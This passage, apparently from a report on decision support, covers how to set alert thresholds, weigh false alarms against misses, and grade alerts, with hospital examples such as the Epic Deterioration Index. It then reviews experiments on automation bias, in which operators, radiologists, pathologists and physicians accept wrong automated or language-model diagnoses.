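| Misses | 20 | 40 |
| PPV | 14% | 38% |
| Cost of false alarms | 495 | 99 |
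| Cost of misses | 400 | 800 |
| Total cost | 895 | 899 |

The totals are almost equal. Setting A flags 416 cases that setting B does not, and 20 of them (4.8%) are real. That is about the break-even probability when a miss is weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm.

The costs have to be multiplied by the number of errors, not the error rates. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) defines an institution's loss as the cost of a miss times the share of incidents missed, plus the cost of a false alarm times the share of normal cases flagged. With costs of 20 and 1, the loss is 4.05 for setting A and 8.01 for B, so A looks twice as good. But this formula gives 100 incidents the same total weight as 9,900 normal cases. To use it correctly, a buyer would first have to build the base rate into the costs.

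The comparison so far assumes that analysts act on every true alert. People often respond less reliably when most alerts are false, so assume instead that analysts act on 70% of true alerts under setting A and 90% under B, and that reviewing each false alarm still adds 1 to the total. Under A, they act on 56 incidents and leave 44 unaddressed, so the total is 495 + 880 = 1,375. Under B, they act on 54 and leave 46, so the total is 99 + 920 = 1,019. Setting A detects 20 more incidents, but analysts act on only two more, and B's total is now about a quarter lower.

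The response rates of 70% and 90% are assumptions, and the next table varies them. The two columns can be read at different rows.

| True alerts acted on | Cost of setting A | Cost of setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 895 | 899 |
| 90% | 1,055 | 1,019 |
| 80% | 1,215 | 1,139 |
| 70% | 1,375 | 1,259 |
| 60% | 1,535 | 1,379 |

The two settings started almost level, so a small difference puts B ahead. B is better even when analysts respond equally well under both settings, unless they act on more than 99% of true alerts. If analysts skip false alarms at the same rate as true alerts, some of the review cost disappears, but B is still better, at 1,009 to 1,227.

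At the dollar prices, a miss costs as much as about 83 false alarms. If analysts act on every true alert, setting A costs about $259,000 a week, compared with $411,000 for setting B. With the assumed response rates, B is slightly cheaper, at $471,000 against $499,000. Setting A becomes cheaper again if analysts act on more than about 73% of its true alerts, so a change in that rate from 70% to 75% would change which setting is better.

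Published experiments can't provide that figure. Dixon's two faulty aids differed by much less than the assumed gap, but even the aid prone to false alarms was right far more often than setting A. A buyer that can't decide between two settings should run each for a few weeks and count how many true alerts staff act on.

### When there are too many alerts to review

The cost rule assumes that somebody reviews every alert. If the team in the invented example can review only 400 of setting A's 575 alerts, it should at least review the 400 with the highest scores. With this approach, called an *alert budget*, the organisation fixes the number of alerts and adjusts the threshold to match.

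The review budget is too small if skipping the highest-scoring unreviewed case would cost more, on average, than reviewing it. For example, if that case has a 10% chance of being real, skipping it costs 2 on average and reviewing it costs 0.9, so the organisation would save money by paying for more review.

A fixed budget works badly when incidents come in clusters. Suppose a team has a budget of 159 alerts, the usual number under setting B, and incidents triple to 300 in one week. Setting B would raise 277 alerts, 180 of them real. With the budget, the team would not see 118 of those alerts, including at least 21 real incidents. A budget therefore needs a rule for calling in more staff when many high-scoring cases arrive at once.

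Process plants have dealt with this problem for decades. Engineers used to limit the number of alarms because each one needed its own light, wiring and space on a wall panel. In the 1980s, digital control systems made alarms almost free, and installers began routinely setting them at 20% and 80% of an instrument's range, whatever the instrument measured.

The industry responded with guidance on alarm rates, mainly in ISA-18.2, a US standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. Under both, an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is acceptable. ISA-18.2 sets the most an operator can manage at about two per ten minutes and classifies more than ten as a flood. The Washington Metro's 8,000 weekly alerts averaged about eight every ten minutes across its whole control room.

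These limits suit alarms that an operator can deal with in a minute or two. For alerts that need investigation, hours of work are a better measure than alerts per hour. Under setting A, an analyst covering the invented system alone, day and night, would get an alert about every 17 or 18 minutes. That rate is well within the guidance, but each review takes 20 minutes, so she would never catch up. Setting A needs about 190 hours of review a week, and setting B needs about 53.

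Muting repeats also reduces the number of alerts. Duke University's hospitals have a system, built by the university's health innovation institute, DIHI, that rescores patients every 20 minutes. After it pages staff about a patient, it sends no more alerts about that patient for six hours. As with the simulated mute of Epic's sepsis alerts, an early false alert could block a later, correct one. It is safer to mute alerts only after somebody has examined the patient.

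### Graded alerts

A system with one threshold treats a case scored 5% and a case scored 90% in the same way. Graded alerts use two or more thresholds, each with its own response. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the best pair of thresholds for a system that can leave a case alone, send it to a person, or act by itself:

- Leave the case alone if *p* is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss.
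- Act without review if *p* is above 1 − (the cost of a review divided by the cost of a needless action).
- Send everything in between to a person.

In the invented example, a review costs $20, a needless action $1,000 and a miss $10,000, so a person should review every case where the probability of a real incident is between 0.2% and 98%. Michigan's MiDAS program acted without review on findings that were right about 15% of the time. If a phone call to the claimant cost $20 and a false accusation did only $100 of harm, the program should have skipped the call only when a finding was at least 80% likely to be right.

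The derivation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, which makes review look better than it is. If analysts wrongly act on one in ten false alarms, the lower threshold rises from 0.2% to 1.2%.

Grading can also separate urgent alerts from those that can wait. The invented system could interrupt analysts with setting B's 159 alerts and put the other 416 cases that setting A flags on a list for quieter hours. Only 20 cases on the list are real. If analysts recognise half of those, the list is worth keeping only when a miss does more than about 40 times as much harm as a false alarm. A buyer whose misses do less harm than that should drop the list, because reviewing it would take staff time and find few real incidents. ISA-18.2 suggests keeping the top tier small, with roughly 5% of alarms at high priority, 15% at medium and 80% at low.

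### The Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses graded alerts based on the Epic Deterioration Index, which combines 31 items from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Becker's Hospital Review's *rwjbarnabas sees 15 drop in mortality with epic predictive tool* reports that in 2023 a committee at the group's main hospital checked how often alerts fired and for which patients, found the system too sensitive, and settled on three tiers: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59, and red from 60.

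The system texts each red alert, with the main reason for it, to the rapid response team, the critical-care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards. The committee bypassed the bedside nurse to save work and avoid delay. According to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, the system sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive care, is receiving comfort care only, or has had a rapid response or a sepsis alert in the past six hours.

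Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients, meaning those whose score reached the red tier. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main figures.

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays with a rapid response team activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |
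| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death fell by 18%. The unadjusted figures imply a fall of 24%, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill to begin with.

A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of everything else that changed. In *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026), Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical officer and a co-author of the study, said the project showed the need to standardise the rapid response teams and have a full team available at all hours. Staff also received training. A better-staffed team might save lives without any alerts, and Rutgers Health reports that the researchers credit the combination. Deaths may also have been falling for unrelated reasons.

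Another difficulty is that the score depends on what staff record, and staff who know about the index may measure vital signs more often. If that pushed more mildly ill patients past 60 and into the high-risk group, the group's death rate would fall even if no lives were saved. Patients whose scores peaked in the fifties would be a useful comparison, because they were in the same hospitals but triggered no red alert. A similar fall in their death rate would point to a cause other than the text messages.

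### Patients just above and below the threshold

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with the same index on four wards at Stanford Hospital, in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. A score of 65 triggered an alert that prompted the patient's nurse and physician to meet and go through a checklist. A patient who peaks at 64 is much like one who peaks at 66, but only the second sets off an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at 65 is probably due to the alert and the staff's response to it.

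Of 9,938 patients, 963 had scores that peaked within seven points of the threshold. At the threshold, the alert cut the share of patients who had a cardiac arrest, a transfer to intensive care or a rapid response call by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). Gallo and colleagues found no such drop in patients whose scores staff couldn't see, which supports the result. But the estimate is imprecise, and it was no longer statistically significant when they included patients more than nine points from the threshold.

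The Stanford study found no significant effect on deaths. It estimated a fall of 0.4 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 5.6-point rise. That range includes the 4.5-point drop in New Jersey, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome that earlier care should prevent, whereas the New Jersey alert was meant to summon the rapid response team.

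The Stanford method is especially useful for setting a threshold because it measures the benefit to patients at the cut-off. If that benefit outweighs the burden of the alerts, the hospital should try a lower threshold. If there is no benefit, it should try a higher one. Stanford had reason to try a lower one, since at 65 the index caught only about 20% of deteriorations in local testing, and about 20% of its alerts were right. The New Jersey study compares having alerts with not having them, so it can't show whether 60 is better than 55 or 65. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, which tested the index at eight Midwestern hospitals, describes the best score for triggering action as still unclear.

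### Different thresholds for different settings

If scores are calibrated and error costs are the same at every ward and site, the cost rule gives them all the same threshold. A different threshold makes sense where scores run too high or too low, help takes longer to arrive, or staff can handle fewer alerts.

One alert threshold may not suit every hospital. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports a test of the model on 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York sites. The model caught 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, and 3% of its alerts were correct. It did worse in smaller hospitals and in children under five, and caught 22% of cases among Black children.

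A lower threshold would catch more cases in these groups, but whether it is worthwhile depends on why the model misses them. If the model scores sick children above healthy ones but scores the whole group too low, a lower threshold fixes the problem. If it can't tell sick children from healthy ones, a lower threshold mostly adds false alarms, and the hospital needs another way to screen those children. The figures for each group are also rough because there are only 189 cases in total, so a hospital that sets many separate thresholds will mostly be fitting them to chance.

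### A minimum accuracy for nurses' decision support

Some research uses "threshold" for the accuracy a system needs before anyone should use it. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, simulates nurses who receive advice from an AI system. The model multiplies how often a nurse follows the advice by how often the advice is wrong:

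Error rate = share of advice followed × (1 − accuracy)

| Nurse and task | Accuracy needed for under 10% errors | For under 20% errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novice, complex task | 89% | 78% |
| Ten years' experience, simple task | 81% | 54% |

The result is close to plain arithmetic, because the novice in the simulation follows about 94% of the advice when accuracy is 89%, and so makes nearly as many errors as the system. The main formula also leaves out the mistakes nurses make when they overrule the system, although Tajima tests a version that includes those mistakes.

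The behavioural data came from 3,502 online workers who used a computer model to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and complexity instead of measuring them, and calls the resulting figures illustrative. These figures tentatively support the view that a system needs to be more accurate when its users are less able to catch its errors.

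A minimum accuracy can't replace an alert threshold, because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A minimum accuracy is better suited to diagnoses, where a hospital could require a higher share to name the correct cause before showing them to newly qualified staff.

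## Recognising when analysts accept a wrong diagnosis

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it doesn't help when an alert detects a real incident and names the wrong cause. The analyst has to catch that error, and ordinary records don't show well whether she does. Suppose that in the invented example, 8 of the week's 80 true alerts name the wrong cause. An analyst who checks nothing agrees with 100% of the diagnoses, one who catches half of the wrong ones agrees with 95%, and one who catches them all agrees with 90%. A manager who looks only at the agreement rate could easily take the first analyst's 100% as a sign that the system works well.

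In an experiment, researchers know which diagnoses are wrong and can record what people looked at before they accepted them.

### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated spacecraft

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and analysed the results of 23. The system kept the cabin air within safe limits until a part such as a valve or sensor failed. An automated aid then raised an alert, displayed a diagnosis and listed steps for handling the fault, and the student ordered the repair. Students could check any diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the click log gave a good record of what a student had looked at. The students also had two small side tasks.

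The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half of the students also saw it fail during practice, when it missed two of ten faults, and got feedback on which faults they had caught. The 100-minute test that followed had 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| Error in the test | Students with a warning only | Students who had also seen misses in practice |
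| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlooked fault 10 (no alert) | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked fault 13 (no alert) | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis of fault 14 | about 74% overall | no difference between groups |

Each group had only about a dozen students, but the difference between the groups at the first miss is too large to put down to chance. The warning alone had little effect. The warned students seem to have learned from one missed fault during the test what the others had learned in practice, because far fewer of them overlooked the next one.

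Students who had seen the aid miss faults during practice opened more readings while it was silent (19 a minute, against 14), but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. When the aid misdiagnosed the fourteenth fault, about three-quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair, even though it had already missed two faults in the same session. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch the readings more between alerts.

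People evidently treat the alert and the diagnosis as separate functions, as Lee and See recommend. Training therefore has to include failures of both. If a hospital's drills cover only patients whom the system failed to flag, nurses get no practice in doubting its diagnosis of sepsis.

### Measuring complacency

In this research, *complacency* means checking a system less than a sensible standard requires. Bahner and colleagues set the standard by working out which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, then gave each student a score:

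Verification score = relevant readings opened before ordering the repair / all relevant readings for that diagnosis

A student who accepts a diagnosis without checking anything scores 0, and one who makes every relevant check scores 1. Without a standard like this, it is easy to call people complacent just because they missed an error, even though someone who checks at a reasonable rate will still miss one occasionally.

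The average score was 0.60. Over the first nine faults, when every diagnosis was right, the students who would later reject the wrong diagnosis averaged 0.89, and those who would later follow it averaged 0.49. So the habit was visible well before it did any harm. It was also specific to diagnoses, since the students who followed the wrong one had watched the readings between alerts as closely as the others and made no more omission errors. An organisation that measures only how well its staff monitor unflagged cases could therefore miss the problem.

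People also check less when checking takes more work. In the first experiment in Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), 42 students used an aid on a revised version of the same task. They opened 98% of the necessary readings when two readings were enough to test the diagnosis, and 93% when the test took three or four. When they also had to adjust the system and see what happened, they completed 91% of the steps. These differences are small, and the students were closely observed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites research showing that users defer more to a system when its output is harder to corroborate.

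### Three routes to the same error

Some people check every necessary reading and still accept a wrong diagnosis. In Bahner's study, about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed to refute the diagnosis. In Manzey's first experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students followed. Eleven of those 18 students had opened every necessary reading. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so it wasn't unusually hard.

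Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had in earlier cases, presumably because they had noticed that something didn't fit. Those who followed it kept to their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues investigated this in a second experiment with 88 students. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. The researchers compared these students' answers with the click log and found three ways they had come to accept it.

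| Route | Students | Click log | Student's account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not looking | 6 | Some necessary readings unopened | Not needed to identify this route |
| Looking without taking it in | 4 | All necessary readings opened | Could not correctly say what they had shown |
| Discounting contrary evidence | 1 | All necessary readings opened | Described the contradiction correctly but gave no clear reason for following the aid |

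Three of the four students who had looked at the readings without taking them in said that the nitrogen flow was normal. It was much too low, but a normal flow would have fitted the aid's wrong diagnosis. These three had apparently seen what the diagnosis led them to expect. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

Eleven people are too few to show how common each route is, and a recall question can't fully separate failing to notice something from forgetting it. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes the same experiment, so it adds no independent evidence. But even a few cases of people looking at information without taking it in are a problem for any hospital or bank that audits its staff by their clicks. If a physician opens the right chart and doesn't notice that it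 contradicts the diagnosis, the audit trail still shows a complete check.

Discounting evidence is different because it can be reasonable. Gauges fail, and an operator who trusts a reliable system over a doubtful gauge may be right. Control-room staff at Enbridge discounted evidence when they attributed the near-absence of pressure beyond Marshall to column separation, although the wrong diagnosis came from a colleague, not an automated system.

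### How success and failure change checking

Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops. When a diagnosis proves correct, people trust the aid more and check it less. Since the aid is usually right, checking less has no bad consequences, and it becomes a habit. When a diagnosis proves wrong, they trust the aid less and check it more. Manzey and colleagues expected failures to have a much stronger effect than successes.

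The 88 students worked in four groups of 22. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and half of the students also saw a wrong diagnosis at the start.

| Students who followed the critical wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had not seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen one at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

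Seeing one wrong diagnosis reduced the share of students who followed the next one from 20% to 5%. Their ratings of trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they continued to check more thoroughly, opening 97% of the necessary readings over two hours, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. A trust survey at the end of the two hours would have missed this difference in behaviour.

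There is less evidence that success makes people careless. Students trusted the aid more as it kept being right, but they did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings, and those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made no more errors than those who had seen five. In the first experiment, students did gradually stop opening readings that were useful but not strictly necessary, which is a sensible way to save effort. Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop. In the invented example, the team would see 72 correct diagnoses a week, or more than 3,700 a year, and checking them would change nothing.

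On nearly the same task, 74% of people in Bahner's experiment followed a wrong diagnosis they had not practised spotting, compared with 43% in Manzey's first experiment and 20% in the second. Reichenbach and colleagues mention that students in Manzey's second experiment first had to pass a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults without the aid, so better skills may explain part of the drop. At these rates, the 8 wrong diagnoses a week in the invented example would lead to about two to six wrong actions.

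### Wrong advice and missing advice

A system that can't identify the cause can give its best guess or no diagnosis. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the effects of wrong and missing advice in another process-control simulation. Two groups worked through several trials with a perfect aid. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group no advice and the other wrong advice. A control group never had an aid.

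People were faster and more accurate when the aid was correct. They took longer and were somewhat less accurate when its advice disappeared, but accuracy fell much further when the advice was wrong. Neither group had reason to expect a failure, so the difference probably came from the kind of failure. People can accept a wrong diagnosis without investigating further, but they have to work one out themselves if the aid gives none.

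This is an argument for letting a system leave the diagnosis blank when it is unsure, or at least show that its confidence is low, as Wickens and colleagues recommend. The argument doesn't apply to missed alerts, which analysts often don't notice.

### Experienced radiologists

The students had at most a few days of training, so one might expect professionals with years of practice to do better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a well-known 2023 test of this by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

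| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the films wrong. It is unclear from the experiment how many of these errors were due to the suggestions, because the radiologists never rated films without one. Radiologists can also reasonably disagree about BI-RADS categories, so some of the errors would have happened anyway.

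*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) did include that comparison. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) and once without it. In ten of the scans, the system had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The table shows how three radiologists at each level judged those ten places, giving 30 judgements per row.

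| Radiologists | Certain there was no aneurysm, without AI | With the false AI mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents, up to a year in neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The residents also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these harmless findings, compared with 9 without the system. Yet they gained the most from it overall, since they found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with its help. Following the system was probably worthwhile for a resident, because a missed aneurysm can kill, while an extra MRI mostly takes time and causes worry.

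With three radiologists per level, one unusually careful neuroradiologist could change the last row. The setup also encouraged deference, because the researchers first showed the radiologists five correct marks to build trust and told them to look at the marks before the original images. That order may matter, since Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first.

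Two radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. This doesn't fit any of Manzey's three routes, because the radiologist has looked, understood and reached the right conclusion. Better training wouldn't remove the pressure to follow up. The hospital would have to make it safe for radiologists to record why the system was wrong and take no further action.

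Clinicians have also accepted wrong automated diagnoses outside controlled experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

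### Time pressure in pathology

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years of experience. The staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. They had a ten-second limit for half of the images in each round. The AI was a working model whose estimates were accurate for about half of the images and far off for many of the others.

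An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the pathologist moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. The change was right 29 times and wrong 38 times.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 wrong changes by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7%. That understates how easily wrong advice swayed people, because the 560 include estimates where the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. However, pathologists often judge the same image differently the second time, and nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation.

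To measure dependence on the AI across all the estimates, the researchers used a ratio:

Dependence = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and she settles on 30%, the result is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its figure. The average was 0.51.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
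| --- | --- | --- |
| Average dependence | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct estimates overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned estimates | 19 points | 28 points |
| Average error in all assisted estimates | 12 points | 12 points |

Under time pressure, pathologists moved closer to the AI's figure but did not switch to a wrong answer more often. The larger error in the overturned estimates is suggestive, but it is based on 19 cases in each column. Rosbach and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results on whether time pressure increases dependence, and a ten-second countdown poorly reproduces the pressure of a long worklist.

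Dependence fell with experience, by about 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale that ran from under 5 years to over 15. The most experienced group was therefore about 0.18 less dependent than the least experienced, but still far from immune. Pathologists who had been more confident in their unaided estimate also changed it less after seeing the system's answer. Those who were more confident in their assisted estimate had changed their answer more, so an analyst's confidence after seeing the system's diagnosis is not evidence that she checked it.

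The AI still cut the typical error from about 14 points to 12 without a time limit, and from 15 to 12 with one.

### Written advice from a language model

A language model can give reasons for its diagnosis, unlike a tool that only produces a number or marks a scan. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of how physicians handle wrong advice from ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six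 recommendations.

| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14 points lower (8 to 20) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18 points lower (10 to 27) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss in the flawed cases was about twice these averages, or around 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. The physicians did not have to use the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group did.

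The trial compared flawed advice with sound advice and had no group without advice, so it can't show whether physicians with a sometimes-wrong assistant did worse than they would have alone. It also had no untrained group, so the 20 hours of training may have helped somewhat. But the training didn't prevent the errors, which fits Bahner's finding that a warning is a weak substitute for seeing the system fail.

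### When outcomes seem to confirm the error

Analysts who accept a wrong diagnosis might learn from what happens next. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this kind of learning with physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

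| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered if treated | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered if untreated | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

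In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and physicians still rated it as moderately effective or better.

The physicians made the error harder to notice by giving the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. At the treatment rates in Experiment 1, this alone meant that about 19 of those 30 patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, so the labels looked right. To detect the error, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients. But physicians left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn much from.

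The same thing can happen on a hospital ward when a system labels a patient with a viral infection as septic. A physician gives antibiotics, the patient recovers as he would have anyway, and everyone involved sees what looks like a successful treatment for sepsis. Similarly, a bank that closes a customer's account on a wrong suspicion may never see the innocent transactions that would have cleared him.

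Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public, so being a physician gave no obvious protection. That may be because the physicians couldn't draw on their medical knowledge, since the disease was invented and they had no patient histories or test results. Kim's neuroradiologists, who resisted the false marks, could look at the artery and judge for themselves. The physicians also weren't told whether anyone had tested the AI, and they could reasonably assume that somebody had. The experiments show that feedback can fail to correct a wrong label, but not how often it fails in a real clinic.

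### Telling good acceptance from bad

Urging analysts to be more sceptical in general would be a mistake, because accepting the system's answer is often the right thing to do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, and 76 of the 87 that compared people with and without AI reported a benefit. Most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

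People also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access would probably have done better if they had deferred to it more.

As with probability matching, the value of an analyst's review depends on which cases she rejects. Suppose an analyst in the invented example, where 72 diagnoses are right and 8 are wrong, rejects one in eight at random. On average she rejects nine correct diagnoses and one wrong one. Her agreement rate is 87.5%, lower than that of a colleague who catches every error, but she does more harm than an analyst who accepts everything.

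To tell these analysts apart, a manager needs to know what share of correct diagnoses each one accepts, and what share of wrong ones. The random sceptic accepts 87.5% of both, while a careful analyst might accept 97% of the correct diagnoses and 25% of the wrong ones. Measuring either share requires cases where somebody has established the true cause independently of the system. With 8 wrong diagnoses a week across the whole team, collecting enough for each analyst would take months.

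An organisation also can't assume these figures from other professions apply to its own analysts. The experts in these experiments were physicians and pathology staff, and the people running the simulated plant were students. A plant operator who can test a diagnosis by starting a spare pump may catch more wrong diagnoses than a radiologist, while a bank investigator may catch fewer because they seldom get a definite answer.

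## Dividing the decision between system and analyst

An organisation that worries about wrong diagnoses can have the system flag cases without showing a diagnosis and leave the analyst to find the cause. It can also let the system act on its own, for example by freezing an account or closing a valve. Researchers call the share of the work that a system takes over its *degree of automation*. The degree rises as the system takes on later steps of the decision and leaves the analyst fewer chances to step in.

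| What the system does | What the analyst still has to do | What happens when the system is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlights data | Decide whether anything is wrong, find the cause, act | She looks in the wrong place and may neglect readings without a mark |
| Flags a case | Confirm the incident, find the cause, act | A false alarm costs a review, and a miss may go unnoticed |
| Names a cause | Test the diagnosis, choose an action | She may treat the wrong problem |
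| Recommends an action | Judge the diagnosis and the action, carry it out | She may take a harmful step without having thought about the cause |
| Acts unless vetoed | Find the error before time runs out | The error takes effect whenever she is busy or unsure |
| Acts alone | Notice the harm afterwards and undo it | The error always takes effect |

### Approval or veto

When nobody reviews an alert, a system that waits for approval does nothing, while one that waits for a veto acts anyway, though the two may look alike on the screen. Suppose the team in the invented example can review only 400 of its 575 weekly alerts and picks them at random. Of the 175 it doesn't review, about 24 are real incidents and 151 are false alarms. Requiring approval would leave the 24 incidents unaddressed, at a cost of about $240,000, while acting unless vetoed would lead to 151 needless actions, at a cost of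 about $150,000.

At these prices the veto is cheaper, provided that the system also identifies the causes correctly. By the cost rule for thresholds, acting by default is cheaper if more than 1,000 / (1,000 + 10,000), or about 9%, of the unreviewed alerts are real. If a team reviews the highest scores first, the share of real alerts among the rest could easily fall below 9%. The calculation also counts a frozen account as a $1,000 expense, which may not reflect the harm to the customer.

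### Telling pilots what is wrong or what to do

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tailplane can cause a stall, but the two cases call for nearly opposite responses. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, used this problem to compare two kinds of aid. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also showed how to respond.

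Both aids helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no aid. The gap was largest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots mostly erred by following the aid when the aircraft's motion contradicted it. They also cite an experiment on military command decisions, in which wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended a single best option.

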